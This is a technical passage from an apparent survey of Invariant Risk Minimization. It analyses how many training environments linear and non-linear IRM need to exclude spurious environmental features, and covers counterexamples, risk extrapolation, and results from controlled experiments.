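The argument treats ‖q‖², the d_e entries of q, and k, which is the same in every environment, as if they were d_e + 2 separate unknowns. Each environment gives one linear equation in these unknowns, with a zero constant term. With d_e + 2 environments in general position, the only solution has every unknown equal to zero, so q = 0 and the predictor ignores the environmental features. The argument also covers IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty, because it uses only the check on overall scale that IRMv1 makes.

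If all the variances are equal, the term σ²‖q‖² is a constant that merges with k. This removes one unknown, so d_e + 1 environments are enough, as the paper states. If the variances differ and E = d_e + 1, the linear equations have a line of non-zero solutions. The first unknown must also equal the squared length of q, which leaves one point on the line where q is not zero.

The three-environment example becomes a counterexample if the third variance is 0.2 instead of 1. The first two environments force the two entries of q to be equal. Call their common value b. The remaining equations are

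2b² − 8b = k  (environments 1 and 2)

0.4b² − 2b = k  (environment 3)

Subtracting one from the other gives 1.6b² = 6b, so b is either 0 or 3.75. The second value gives k = −1.875. With μ_c = σ_c = 1, the weight on z_c has to satisfy 2a − a² = −1.875, and the larger root is a ≈ 2.696. The false feature is therefore

2.696 z_c + 3.75 (z_e1 + z_e2).

We check this in the next table. The best coefficient is twice the mean for y = +1, divided by the variance.

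| Environment | Mean | Variance | Best coefficient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), variance 1 | 17.70 | 35.39 | 1 | 0.15% |
| (1, 3), variance 1 | 17.70 | 35.39 | 1 | 0.15% |
| (2, −1), variance 0.2 | 6.45 | 12.89 | 1 | 3.6% |

The feature is feasible in all three environments, and its error is far below 15.9% in each. It is the global minimum of the IRM objective, even though E (3) is greater than d_e (2). When the means reverse, its error rises to 98% in the first two environments and 62% in the third.

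With these means, this failure occurs for any third variance below about 0.27, where a false solution exists that beats the optimal invariant predictor. Between about 0.27 and 25.7, no false solution exists. Above about 25.7, one exists, but it has a higher error than the invariant predictor in every training environment. So three environments are sometimes enough here, but the exceptions have nonzero probability.

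A fourth environment removes the problem. If its mean were (0, 2), for example, the false feature would stay feasible only if the environment's variance were exactly 0.467. The safe number of environments with unequal variances is therefore d_e + 2.

One extra environment hardly matters when d_e is large, but it matters more in small test problems with a single environmental feature and two training environments. If that feature has mean 2 and variance 1 in one environment, and mean 1 and variance 0.2 in the other, then the predictor 3.18z_c + 2.5z_e is feasible in both. Its errors are 2.2% and 4.6%, so IRM would choose it over the invariant predictor. This example is compatible with the paper's own simulation, in which IRM started to work as soon as E passed d_e, because the false solution exists only for some combinations of means and variances.

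There appears to be no published correction. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, repeat the count of d_e + 1 for IRM. They weaken the variance condition, requiring only that at least two environments have different variances. This doesn't fix the boundary case for IRM, because the false solution depends on unequal variances.

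Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) come closer in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. They study predictors that are *calibrated* in every training environment, meaning that, for example, 90% of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.9 have the positive label. They prove that if the environments are in general position, a linear classifier calibrated in more than 2d_e of them gives no weight to the environmental features. The theorem applies to a feasible IRM pair in the Gaussian model, because the pair outputs the true probability given its features and is therefore calibrated.

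Wald and colleagues define general position more strictly than the IRM papers do. They require that, for every non-zero vector v, the points Σ_e v + μ_e do not all lie on one line (or, in higher dimensions, one hyperplane), where Σ_e is the covariance matrix of the environmental features. This condition excludes the counterexample. With v = (−1.875, −1.875), the three points are (1.125, −0.875), (−0.875, 1.125) and (1.625, −1.375), which lie on one line because the coordinates of each add up to 0.25. However, their theorem would require five environments for this problem, when four are enough. The number is higher partly because they allow any covariance matrix in each environment.

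### A predictor that uses only environmental features

That IRM's solution uses some environmental information could in principle be harmless, if the amount were tiny and the test environments were not extreme. Theorem 5.3 of the paper rules out this comfort. When E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, a feasible predictor exists that ignores the invariant features completely. It still has a lower error than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

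σ_e μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c,

provided the classes are not too unbalanced. The predictor is the false feature p·z_e on its own. The left side is its signal-to-noise ratio, and the right side is the same ratio for the invariant features. In the two-environment example the ratios are 2.83 and 1, and the errors are 0.23% and 15.9%.

IRM would not choose this predictor, since adding z_c lowers the risk further. But the theorem shows that even if a model both satisfies the constraint and fits the training data well, this is no evidence that it has learned any invariant feature.

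How often the inequality holds depends on μ̃, which has no simple general formula, so Rosenfeld and colleagues ran simulations. They drew a base vector from a standard Gaussian and drew each environment's mean around it, with a variance of 4 in every dimension. All environments had the same σ_e². With σ_e² = 1, σ_eμ̃ closely followed √(d_e − E).

When the variances are equal, σ_e²μ̃ is the distance from the origin to the flat surface through all the training means, which was a line in the example above. Each new environment adds a dimension to that surface, leaving one fewer direction in which it can be separated from the origin. The squared distance therefore shrinks by roughly one unit per environment.

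If μ_c also comes from a standard Gaussian and σ_c = 1, the invariant ratio ‖μ_c‖/σ_c is about √d_c. The two ratios are then equal when E is about d_e − σ_e²d_c. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant dimensions and σ_e² = 1, a purely environmental predictor would beat the invariant one when there were fewer than about 90 training environments. If the environmental features were noisier, with σ_e² = 4, this threshold would be about 60.

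These numbers depend on the environments' means varying equally in all directions. If real environments differ in only a few directions, the surface through their means has few dimensions, and its distance from the origin stops shrinking after a few environments. Adding more environments of the same kind would then never produce the crossover.

### Penalising differences in risk

Several later methods keep the aim of IRM but change the penalty. Risk extrapolation (REx) minimises the average risk plus a penalty proportional to the variance of the risk across environments. In the Gaussian model, an invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment, so its penalty is zero, while the risk of a predictor that relies on changing features would normally vary.

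With E ≤ d_e, this penalty can fail for the same reason as IRM's. If the variances are equal, the false feature p·z_e has the same distribution in every training environment. In the two-environment example, the false predictor has an error of 0.13% in both environments, so its penalty is zero and its average risk is lower than the optimal invariant predictor's. It therefore does better on the penalised objective for every penalty weight, including an infinite one.

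If the variances differ, Rosenfeld and colleagues choose p so that p·μ_e = σ_e μ̃, with the standard deviation in place of the variance. The signal-to-noise ratio of p·z_e is then μ̃ in every environment, so its classification error is constant and the penalty on the variance of that error is again zero. This predictor uses only environmental features, and it beats the invariant one under about the same conditions as before. Repeating the simulations with the modified equation gave very similar results.

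REx does better than IRM in the boundary case above. The false predictor there has errors of 0.15%, 0.15% and 3.6%, so a large enough penalty on the variance of the risk would rule it out, even though it satisfies IRM's constraint. This reduces the number of environments needed by about one, but that number still grows with d_e in the same way.

### Does the result depend on the simple covariances?

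The Gaussian model gives all the environmental features in an environment the same variance and no correlation with each other. Real environments also differ in how their features vary together, so a reader might suspect that IRM fails only because the model's environments differ in so few ways.

Chen and colleagues, including two of the original authors, tested this by giving each environment its own covariance matrix with a random component. They proved that IRM still fails when E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. In that case, there is a direction u for which the variance of u·z_e equals its mean in every training environment, so the best weight on this purely environmental feature is 2 in all of them. IRM's constraint depends only on the best classifier, which is determined by means and covariances together, so changes in one can offset changes in the other. The extra variation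 does contain information about which features are invariant, and the same paper gives a method that uses this information and needs far fewer environments.

They also prove a result about ERM that applies to any linear classifier, including one that IRM produces. In terms of the model here, suppose a classifier reaches an accuracy of at least F(2‖μ_c‖/σ) in every training environment, where σ² is the smallest variance that any feature can have. Then its error is at least 50% in every environment with the same covariances and reversed environmental means.

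If the classifier's weights are scaled to length 1, an accuracy that high requires a total mean output of at least 2‖μ_c‖ for y = +1. The invariant features can contribute at most ‖μ_c‖, so the environmental features must contribute at least as much as the invariant features do. When the means of the environmental features reverse, their contribution cancels or outweighs that of the invariant features.

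In the examples here, the required accuracy is F(2), or 97.7%. With two environments, ERM and IRM both exceeded it, reaching 99.87%. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes E ≤ d_e, but this argument does not depend on the number of environments. More environments can protect a linear classifier from reversal only by making such high training accuracy unattainable or by causing the training method to select a classifier with lower training accuracy.

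## Do more environments help when the data are non-linear?

Non-linear data have no known threshold like the d_e + 1 or d_e + 2 of the linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for any number of training environments, some predictor has almost no IRMv1 penalty and does not use the environmental features on nearly all the training data, but does use them in environments far from the training ones. Adding environments weakens this result only as the training environments come close to covering all the possible ones.

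Theorem 6.1 of their paper keeps the Gaussian features of the linear model but lets f, which maps the hidden features to the input x, be any injective function. The featurizer Φ may also be any function, so it can recover z_c and z_e exactly and treat them differently in different regions of the input space. The classifier on top stays linear. The theorem concerns the penalised objective because the exact IRM constraint is hard to analyse in this setting. The version below sets σ_e² = 1 in every environment.

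### The construction

In environment e, the environmental features cluster around μ_e for positive examples and around −μ_e for negative ones. Draw a ball of radius √(εd_e) around each of these 2E centres, where ε is a number greater than 1. The featurizer follows two rules:

- If z_e lies inside any ball, output z_c and replace z_e with zeros.
- If z_e lies outside every ball, output both z_c and z_e.

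The classifier gives z_c the same weights as the optimal invariant predictor and gives z_e the weights that minimise the pooled training risk. Inside the balls, zeros replace z_e, so its weights have no effect and the classifier is the optimal invariant predictor. Outside the balls, it is the ERM predictor (here, the best linear classifier on the hidden features).

Nearly all training points lie inside the balls. A point's squared distance from its own centre is a sum of d_e squared standard Gaussians, which averages d_e and rarely strays far from that average when d_e is large. The chance that it exceeds εd_e is at most

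p = exp( −d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8 ).

With d_e = 100 and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million, so it would take at least about 270,000 training examples to expect even one on which this predictor differs from the optimal invariant one.

The penalty is small for the same reason. Inside the balls, the environmental weights multiply zeros, so changing them has no effect. The balls come in mirror-image pairs, so being inside one gives no information about the label, and the weights on z_c remain optimal there. Only points outside the balls contribute to the gradient, which is at most about p times the typical size of the features there. The penalty squares the gradient, so it is at most proportional to p² times (c·d_e + the mean squared length of the training means), where c depends only on ε. Since p shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so does the penalty.

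The false predictor usually has a lower training risk than the invariant one, because the ERM weights tend to fit better outside the balls. This reduction in risk is proportional to p, while the penalty is λ times a quantity proportional to p². For any fixed λ, the reduction therefore exceeds the penalty once d_e is large enough. For a fixed d_e, the penalty exceeds the reduction once λ is large enough, and at λ = ∞ the false predictor is infeasible because its gradient is not exactly zero.

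REx, which penalises differences in risk, also fails to rule out this predictor. The predictor's classification error can differ between training environments only because of points outside the balls, so the variance of that error is at most p²/4.

### What happens in a new environment

Now suppose that the mean μ_new of a test environment is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e away from all 2E centres, for some δ > 0. The theorem states that the predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction q of the test points, where

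q = 2E / (√π · δ) · exp(−δ²).

Matching ERM is harmful if the correlations have reversed. Let μ_new = −Σ α_e μ_e, with weights α_e that are not negative. The error in the new environment exceeds 0.975 − q if

Σ α_e ‖μ_e‖² ≥ ( ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β₀|/2 + σ_ERM ) / (1 − γ).

The left side measures how far the reversed features shift the classifier's output towards the wrong label. On the right, β₀ is the classifier's intercept, which is zero when the classes are equally common, and σ_ERM is the standard deviation of the ERM classifier's output within a class. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how well one pooled classifier suits the separate environments. In each environment, the environmental part of the pooled classifier's average output must be at least 1 − γ times what that environment's own best weights would give. When the inequality holds, the average output is at least two standard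 deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the error is at least F(2), or 97.7%. The theorem's bound is this figure rounded down, minus q.

With d_e = 100, E = 10, ε = 2 and δ = 3, q is about 0.0005, so the error would exceed 97.4%.

### How different must the new environment be?

In a conference talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues described the failure as occurring on any test distribution "slightly different" from the training ones, but the published constants don't support that. In the example, the test mean has to be (√2 + 3) · 10, or about 44, away from every centre. Two means drawn from a standard Gaussian prior in 100 dimensions are only about √200, or 14, apart. The paper's scaling argument is correct, since the required distance grows as √(d_e log E), only slightly faster than typical separations, which grow as √d_e. But at d_e = 100, the constants still make the required distance about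 three times the typical separation.

Most of this gap comes from an error in the proof. To bound the share of test points in a ball, the proof encloses the ball in a half-space whose edge is δ√d_e, or 30, from the test mean. It then uses √d_e, or 10, as the standard deviation of the test points in that direction. The correct value is 1, so the edge is 30 standard deviations away, not 3 as the proof assumes. The theorem remains true, but it requires a much larger distance than necessary. With the correct standard deviation, a distance of about 18 gives the same q.

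Even 18 is too conservative, because a ball fills only a small part of the half-space that contains it. The next table uses exact chi-squared probabilities for d_e = 100 and E = 10. All the means, including the new one, are drawn from a standard Gaussian prior. Both columns give upper bounds, and the last column is averaged over draws of the means.

| ε | Training points outside the balls | Points from a new environment inside a ball |
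|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1.75 | 0.0005% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 8% |

At ε = 1.75, about 5 in a million training points lie outside the balls, but more than 99% of the points from a new environment do. An ordinary new draw from the same prior is therefore different enough, and the paper's description is right.

The predictor also fails when the test mean is reversed but has the usual length. In one example, ten training means of length 10 are at right angles to one another, which is roughly what the prior produces, and a test mean of length 10 points in the opposite direction to their average. The test mean is 11.7 from the nearest centres. With ε = 1.5, at most 0.2% of the test points fall inside a ball, and the predictor gets more than 99% of all test points wrong. The optimal invariant predictor, with ‖μ_c‖/σ_c = 1 as before, gets 15.9% wrong.

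Exactly reversing one training environment, however, does not harm this predictor. If μ_new = −μ_e, positive test examples fall inside a ball, where that environment's negative examples were. A test that only reverses the training environments, like the one in Chen and colleagues' theory, would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Why counting environments no longer works

The non-linear result matters most where the number of environments, E, exceeds the number of environmental dimensions, d_e, because IRM provably succeeds there in the linear case. With fewer environments, such as 10 for 100 environmental dimensions, even a linear featurizer can go wrong. In the linear proofs, each environment adds an equation that the featurizer must satisfy, until only the invariant features satisfy them all. A non-linear featurizer can take any form, so it can satisfy the equations from any number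 of environments and still use environmental features.

An example with one environmental feature makes this concrete. Suppose two training environments have μ_e = 1 and μ_e = 3, both with variance 1. That is enough for linear IRM, which must ignore z_e. Now consider the feature

s = sin(πz_e / 4).

The sine curve is symmetric about z_e = 2, halfway between the two positive means, and about z_e = −2, halfway between the two negative ones. Reflection about these points turns one environment's distributions into the other's without changing s, so s has exactly the same relation to the label in both environments. Its sign matches the label 84% of the time in each.

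A featurizer that outputs z_c and the sign of s satisfies the exact IRM constraint, not only the finite-penalty version. With μ_c = σ_c = 1, its training error is 9.7%, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor. Its error rises to 41% in an environment with μ_e = −2.

A third environment with μ_e = 2 would rule out this particular sine wave, because the sign of s would match the label 95% of the time there, but other features would take its place. Such a feature can be built from a region of the environmental feature space that contains a share a of the positive examples and a different share b of the negative ones, with the same a and b in every training environment. The region must satisfy 2E conditions but can have any shape. Lyapunov's convexity theorem and the linear independence of distinct Gaussian densities together guarantee that such a region exists for any finite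 E, if the 2E distributions are all different.

The guarantee is only that the region exists, and the region might carry very little information about the label. The guarantee also fails if one training environment is the exact mirror image of another, because a and b must then be equal. So two well-chosen environments could remove a cue that thousands of similar ones would leave in place.

Arjovsky and colleagues expected that enough diverse environments would reveal the invariant predictor in the non-linear case too, but they could not state a non-linear version of their "general position" condition and prove that it almost always holds. If the featurizer can be any function, the region argument shows that no condition satisfied by almost every finite set of Gaussian environments would be enough to reveal the invariant predictor.

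### Covering the space

The ball construction becomes less harmful as E grows, because each environment adds two balls in which the predictor behaves well. It stops causing harm once the balls contain most of the points that a new environment might produce. Under the standard Gaussian prior with ε = 1.75, a new point lies in an average of one ball when E is about 1,800 for d_e = 100, or about 1.1 million for d_e = 200. The required number of environments grows exponentially with d_e, whereas the linear threshold grows in proportion to it.

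Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that IRM would have no purpose with such coverage, because ERM, or a method that minimises the largest training risk, should do just as well. This is reasonable for typical new environments, but the claim about ERM is too strong for worst-case error, because ERM's solution depends on how often each kind of environment occurs as well as whether it occurs.

In the earlier worked example with one environmental feature, μ_e varied around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. With unlimited environments, every range of μ_e appears in training. But the linear ERM classifier still gives z_e as much weight as z_c, and its error where μ_e = −2 is 76%, compared with 16% for the optimal invariant predictor. Minimising the largest training risk would remove the reliance on z_e in this example, because the training data would include environments with very negative means. The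 authors' argument is therefore stronger for that method than for ERM.

### Would training find such a predictor?

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad near-solution exists, but not that gradient descent on a neural network would reach it. A featurizer that switches off z_e inside certain balls looks contrived, and a network might find a simpler rule first. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, whereas Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare the two methods by the number of samples they need.

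This objection limits what the theorem implies for experiments, but it gives little support to IRM as a principle. If the objective can prefer a bad predictor, success depends on the optimiser or the network architecture rather than on the IRM constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that two environments often work in practice because, in those problems, a featurizer can make the relation between its features and the label match across environments only by extracting the causal invariance. That may be true of particular datasets, but someone has to show it for each one.

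A less contrived predictor does the same kind of damage. It finds which of the 2E centres is nearest to z_e and returns that centre's label. With d_e = 100, E = 1,000 and the standard Gaussian prior, its average training error is below one in a million, even though E is ten times d_e. If it gives confident probabilities, its risk and penalty are both close to zero, whereas the optimal invariant predictor has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.36. ERM with an unrestricted network would select the nearest-centre rule over the invariant predictor, and so would IRMv1 unless λ were enormous. If one of the training environments then reversed exactly, the rule would get almost every example wrong.

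### The role of overlap

The nearest-centre rule succeeds in training because the environments barely overlap, and the theorem's example depends on the same separation. When two means are 14 apart and the noise along the line between them has standard deviation 1, the environment of an example can be identified from its features alone. IRM can detect a changing relation only by comparing similar feature values across environments, and environments this far apart have almost none in common.

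How serious this objection is depends on the data. Environments can be far apart even when no single feature changes much. Under the standard prior, each of the 100 coordinates of the mean varies between environments by about one standard deviation of the noise, and these small differences add up. If each coordinate varied by only a tenth as much, two means would be about 1.4 apart and the environments would overlap heavily. Nearly all points from a new environment would then fall inside the balls, where the false predictor does not use z_e, so Theorem 6.1 would predict no failure there.

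The sine example doesn't depend on separation in this way. Its two environments have means only two standard deviations apart, and the constraint still holds exactly. Overlap therefore weakens Theorem 6.1 more than it weakens the general point that an unrestricted featurizer can evade the constraint.

### Restricting the featurizer

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested in their talk that limiting the complexity of Φ might allow an improvement over ERM. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a version of IRM in which featurizers and classifiers are continuous functions. They proved that, under four conditions, every exact solution minimises the worst-case risk, for squared error and for cross-entropy. They split the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and allow every environment in which Y has the same distribution given X₁. They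 require the whole distribution of Y given Φ(X) to be the same across environments, whereas the original IRM requires only the same best classifier.

Three of the conditions are fairly mild. The training data must cover all values of X₁, the feature space must have more dimensions than X₁, and the distribution of Y must meet a regularity requirement that depends on the loss. The fourth is that every featurizer invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all possible environments. This assumes that there are already enough training environments, so the result doesn't show how many are needed. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found sufficient conditions for this assumption in their setting. They also don't analyse IRMv1.

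Continuity does not guarantee that condition. The sine feature is continuous, and the whole distribution of the label given s is the same in both training environments but changes in other environments. The ball construction doesn't need a sharp boundary either, since a featurizer could introduce z_e gradually across a thin shell. A useful restriction would have to exclude such functions while keeping those needed to undo f.

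### Recovering the hidden features first

Researchers have had more success using the environments to recover the hidden features, without using labels. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023) assume that d hidden variables are Gaussian with linear causal relations between them. An unknown injective and differentiable function turns these variables into the observed data. Each new environment changes the mechanism of a single hidden variable, and the learner does not know which one.

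They proved that if the environments together change every hidden variable, the data determine the hidden variables up to an invertible linear map. With d hidden variables, this takes at least d such environments besides the unaltered one, and d − 2 are provably too few. If each intervention also cuts the variable off from its causes, only the order and scale of the variables remain undetermined. The required number of environments therefore grows linearly with the number of hidden variables, even though the mixing is non-linear.

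The method trains a network to distinguish the unaltered data from the data in each of the other environments. For Gaussian variables, the log-odds between two environments are a quadratic function of the hidden variables, so the last layer of the network has that form, and the layers below must learn to recover the variables. In simulations with 10 hidden variables and 100 observed ones, a linear map of the learned features explained 97% of the variance in the true hidden variables, compared with 78% for a variational autoencoder, a standard method for learning hidden features. On images of ten moving balls, whose coordinates were the 20 hidden variables, the method explained 83% of the variance and the autoencoder 33%.

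This approach avoids the failures above because it compares the full distribution of inputs across environments, whereas IRM checks only the relation between features and label. A sine wave that happened to satisfy IRM's constraint would not reproduce all these distributions. Once the hidden variables are recovered, choosing invariant features is a linear problem again. But the assumptions are demanding. Buchholz and colleagues show that their result fails if the noise can have any distribution, and a new hospital or camera rarely changes just one hidden variable. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) extends the theory to more general environments, provided they differ enough from one another.

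## What do controlled experiments show as training environments are added?

The linear theory predicts that IRM's error in reversed environments drops suddenly once E exceeds d_e. This happened in the simulation closest to the theory. In other simulations, the drop was gradual, did not occur, or also occurred for ERM, depending mainly on how the researchers generated the environments.

### A sudden change in the Gaussian model

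Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their theorem in the simulation introduced earlier, where three invariant dimensions allow 71.9% accuracy and six environmental ones allow 99.8%. They ran it five times, each time with new training data and new environmental parameters from the same distribution, but kept the invariant parameters the same. They tested each predictor with and without reversing the environmental means.

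With up to six training environments, IRM and ERM performed about equally, very well without the reversal and very badly with it. With seven or more, IRM's accuracy in the reversed environments rose sharply to near that of the optimal invariant predictor, while ERM still did very badly there. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers. As a rough guide to the gap, a classifier that combined both kinds of feature in the best way would misclassify more than 99% of the reversed examples, compared with 28.1% for the optimal invariant predictor.

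IRM occasionally found the invariant solution with only six environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the false solution is then a single point instead of a whole subspace, which makes it harder for the optimiser to find. This may be part of the reason, but the earlier example with two environments and two environmental features also had E = d_e, and a continuous path of feasible predictors still led from the invariant solution to the false one.

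These results depended on careful tuning of λ and the learning rate. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, found a similar sensitivity on Colored MNIST. The published IRM code raises λ abruptly during training, and it worked only if the jump came after roughly 200 to 300 steps. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, made the jump unnecessary.

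### Three small problems with three different results

The linear unit tests of Aubin and colleagues are three small problems, each with five invariant and five environmental features. The researchers varied the number of training environments, E, from 2 to 10, with 10,000 examples per environment, and repeated everything 50 times. They measured each method's error after shuffling the environmental features, and compared it with the error of an *oracle*, which is ERM trained on data with those features shuffled. Each problem also has a "scrambled" version, in which a random rotation mixes all ten features.

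**Example 1** is a regression problem like the earlier one, with five causes of the target and five effects. Only the noise level changes between environments. The table gives the mean squared errors with three training environments.

| Noise level | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

The paper's equations present the noise levels as variances, but they must be standard deviations, because the oracle's errors are almost exactly five times the squares of the noise levels. Most of the error in the noisier environments is unavoidable. The largest excess error over the oracle is 1.34 for IRMv1 and 4.29 for ERM.

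IRMv1 stayed close to the oracle as E varied, and it does not need more environments than environmental features here. Its gradient has the same form as in the earlier regression with a single effect, so two noise levels are again enough to force the weights on the effects to zero, however many effects there are. Aubin and colleagues also found that, with three environments, adding environmental features did not hurt IRMv1.

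IRMv1's success on Example 1 depends on the scale of the problem's weights. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, drew the weights that link causes, target and effects from Gaussians of two scales. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four versions of the problem with the larger weights (scale 0.35) but lost in all four with the smaller ones (scale 0.1). Small weights make the effects mostly noise, so ERM gains less by using them. Xiao and Madhyastha also suspect that IRMv1 works worse when the true weights are far from 1, the fixed value of its dummy classifier.

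Example 2 imitates the cows and camels problem. The animal features determine the label completely, but they are a hundred times smaller than the background features, which match the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the first three environments. With three environments, IRMv1's errors were 0.43, 0.50 and 0.42, slightly worse than ERM's 0.40, 0.47 and 0.40. A classifier that used only the background would have exactly the same errors as IRMv1.

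This problem tests the optimiser more than the effect of adding environments. Because the animal features alone allow zero error, ERM with unlimited data and perfect optimisation would solve it with a single environment. In practice, the animal features are so small that a classifier needs very large weights to use them, and gradient descent takes a long time to reach those weights.

Example 3 is the Gaussian model with the same noise in every environment, so the theoretical threshold for exact IRM is d_e + 1, or six environments. Each environmental mean is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The environmental features alone nearly always separate the classes within a training environment, whereas the invariant features leave an error of about 1%. With three environments, IRMv1 and ERM both had errors of 0.47 to 0.49, close to guessing. Aubin and colleagues report that IRMv1 approached the best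 possible error at around six environments.

### What longer training changed

Koyama and Yamaguchi reran Examples 2 and 3 with the same code but trained five times as long. The table gives the average test errors.

| E | Example 2: ERM | Example 2: IRM | Example 3: ERM | Example 3: IRM | Example 3 scrambled: ERM | Example 3 scrambled: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
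| 5 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

On Example 2, the extra training almost eliminated ERM's error, even with three environments, but did not improve IRM's. IRM's error is within 0.01 of a background-only classifier's at every E, so adding environments made no difference.

On Example 3, both methods improved as E increased, and neither changed suddenly between five and seven environments. The spread of IRM's results was about ±0.22 at both values of E, nearly as large as the average, which suggests that some runs solved the problem while others stayed near chance. IRM's only clear lead over ERM was at E = 5 in the unscrambled version (0.23 against 0.37), and it disappeared in the scrambled version (0.38 against 0.36). Scrambling is a rotation, which doesn't change what exact IRM can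 learn. The lead may therefore come from the optimiser, which adjusts each coordinate separately, or from random variation, since there were only five random datasets.

Wang and colleagues also reran the classification tests for every E from 2 to 10, with 50 random seeds, and averaged the error over E test environments. On Example 3, IRM and ERM both needed more than six environments to match the oracle. The researchers then varied the noise in the environmental features between environments, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.3, but this hardly changed the results for either method. As shown earlier, exact IRM may need seven environments instead of six when the noise varies, but trained IRM was already too far from the ideal for that difference to show.

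### Why ERM's error can fall too

ERM improves on Example 3 even though it has no invariance constraint. How it uses the environmental features depends largely on the average of their means across the training environments. Suppose these means are independent draws from a Gaussian with centre m and variance τ² in each of the d_e dimensions. If m is zero, draws in opposite directions partly cancel, and the length of the average over E environments is about τ√(d_e/E). As E grows, the environmental features therefore become less predictive in the pooled data, and ERM relies on them less.

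ERM also benefits when E exceeds d_e, for much the same reason as IRM. With d_e environments or fewer, the training means are all equal along some direction, and ERM can use that direction without reducing its weight. With more environments, the means generally differ along every direction. This variation acts as extra noise in the pooled data, so ERM gives the environmental features smaller weights. The effect is large in Example 3, where the means vary ten times as much across environments as the features do within one.

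We can estimate the size of both effects for ERM with squared-error loss and unlimited data. In suitable units, the invariant features contribute an average of 5 to the output in favour of the correct label. The environmental features typically contribute about 80 in training with three environments, 3 with seven and 1 with ten. Shuffling gives half the test examples an environmental feature from the wrong class, and ERM misclassifies most of those when the environmental contribution is well above 5. The predicted test errors at E = 3, 5, 7 and 10 are about 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, close to ERM's measured errors, so the way the environments were generated is enough to explain why ERM improves as environments are added.

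If m is not zero, adding environments does not reduce ERM's weight on the environmental features to zero, because the average of the means approaches m as the number of environments E grows, and the features remain useful in the pooled data. Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate this weight as 2m/σ_e². With unlimited environments, the exact weight is 2m/(σ_e² + τ²), because the variation between environments, τ², adds to the noise.

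This difference explains why Rosenfeld and colleagues' simulation favours IRM so much more than Example 3 does. Their environmental features allowed 99.8% accuracy even in new environments, which is possible only if the distribution of means is centred far from zero. ERM therefore kept using those features at every E. In Example 3 the distribution is centred at zero, and ERM was also succeeding by the time IRM had enough environments to succeed. Cows stand on grass more often than camels do almost everywhere, so for such cues a distribution centred away from zero seems more realistic.

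### When E never reaches the threshold

Chen and colleagues studied a harder Gaussian problem with three invariant and 32 environmental dimensions. They varied the number of training environments, E, from 3 to 15, with 1,000 examples per environment, and tested on data with the environmental means reversed. The invariant features alone would allow 95.8% accuracy.

ERM and IRM both needed far more environments than the feature-matching methods the paper advocates. The experiment never used close to the 33 or so environments that exact IRM requires, so IRM's poor result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test what happens above that threshold.

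The environmental means again came from a distribution centred on zero, but 15 environments were too few for this to help ERM much. With a variance of 10 in each of 32 dimensions, the average of 15 means has a squared length of about 21, compared with 3 for the invariant mean. The training means are also still identical along 18 independent directions.

The researchers chose the penalty and learning rate using average accuracy in the test environments, which gave IRM an advantage that a real user wouldn't have. The five runs for each method used the same data with different random seeds, so their spread shows the variation from training but not from the choice of environments.

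In the same paper, Chen and colleagues ran a test with real digits, adding a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST images in 12 training environments. The average noise pattern depended on the digit in training, which made it a useful cue, but it was unrelated to the digit in the test environments. The table gives the average test accuracy for three networks.

| Network | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| One layer (24 units) | 58.6% | 59.0% |
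| Three layers (128, 50 and 24 units) | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Three layers (24 units each) | 62.1% | 62.3% |

The differences are no larger than the variation between runs. In this test, each digit had the same average noise pattern in every training environment, and only the way the pixels varied together changed. The 12 environments therefore differed less than one might expect from their number.

### Which environments, as well as how many

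Changing the training environments can affect IRM's test accuracy even if E stays the same. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), IRM trained on the standard pair of Colored MNIST environments classified 66.8% of images correctly in the usual reversed test environment. With a training pair where colour matched the label 80% and 20% of the time, it classified 72.2% correctly, close to the 75% that shape alone allows.

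The paper gives ERM's accuracy as 17.1%, apparently for the standard pair. With the other pair, colour predicts the label correctly exactly half the time in the pooled data, so ERM would not benefit from using it either. A fair comparison would require training ERM on the same two environments.

Adding similar environments can also fail to correct IRMv1's mistake. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a problem with two binary features. The invariant feature disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and the environmental feature disagrees at a rate β that varies between environments. Any two different environments determine the full set of invariant predictors. But IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty produces a predictor that relies on the environmental feature, and adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 does not change that predictor.

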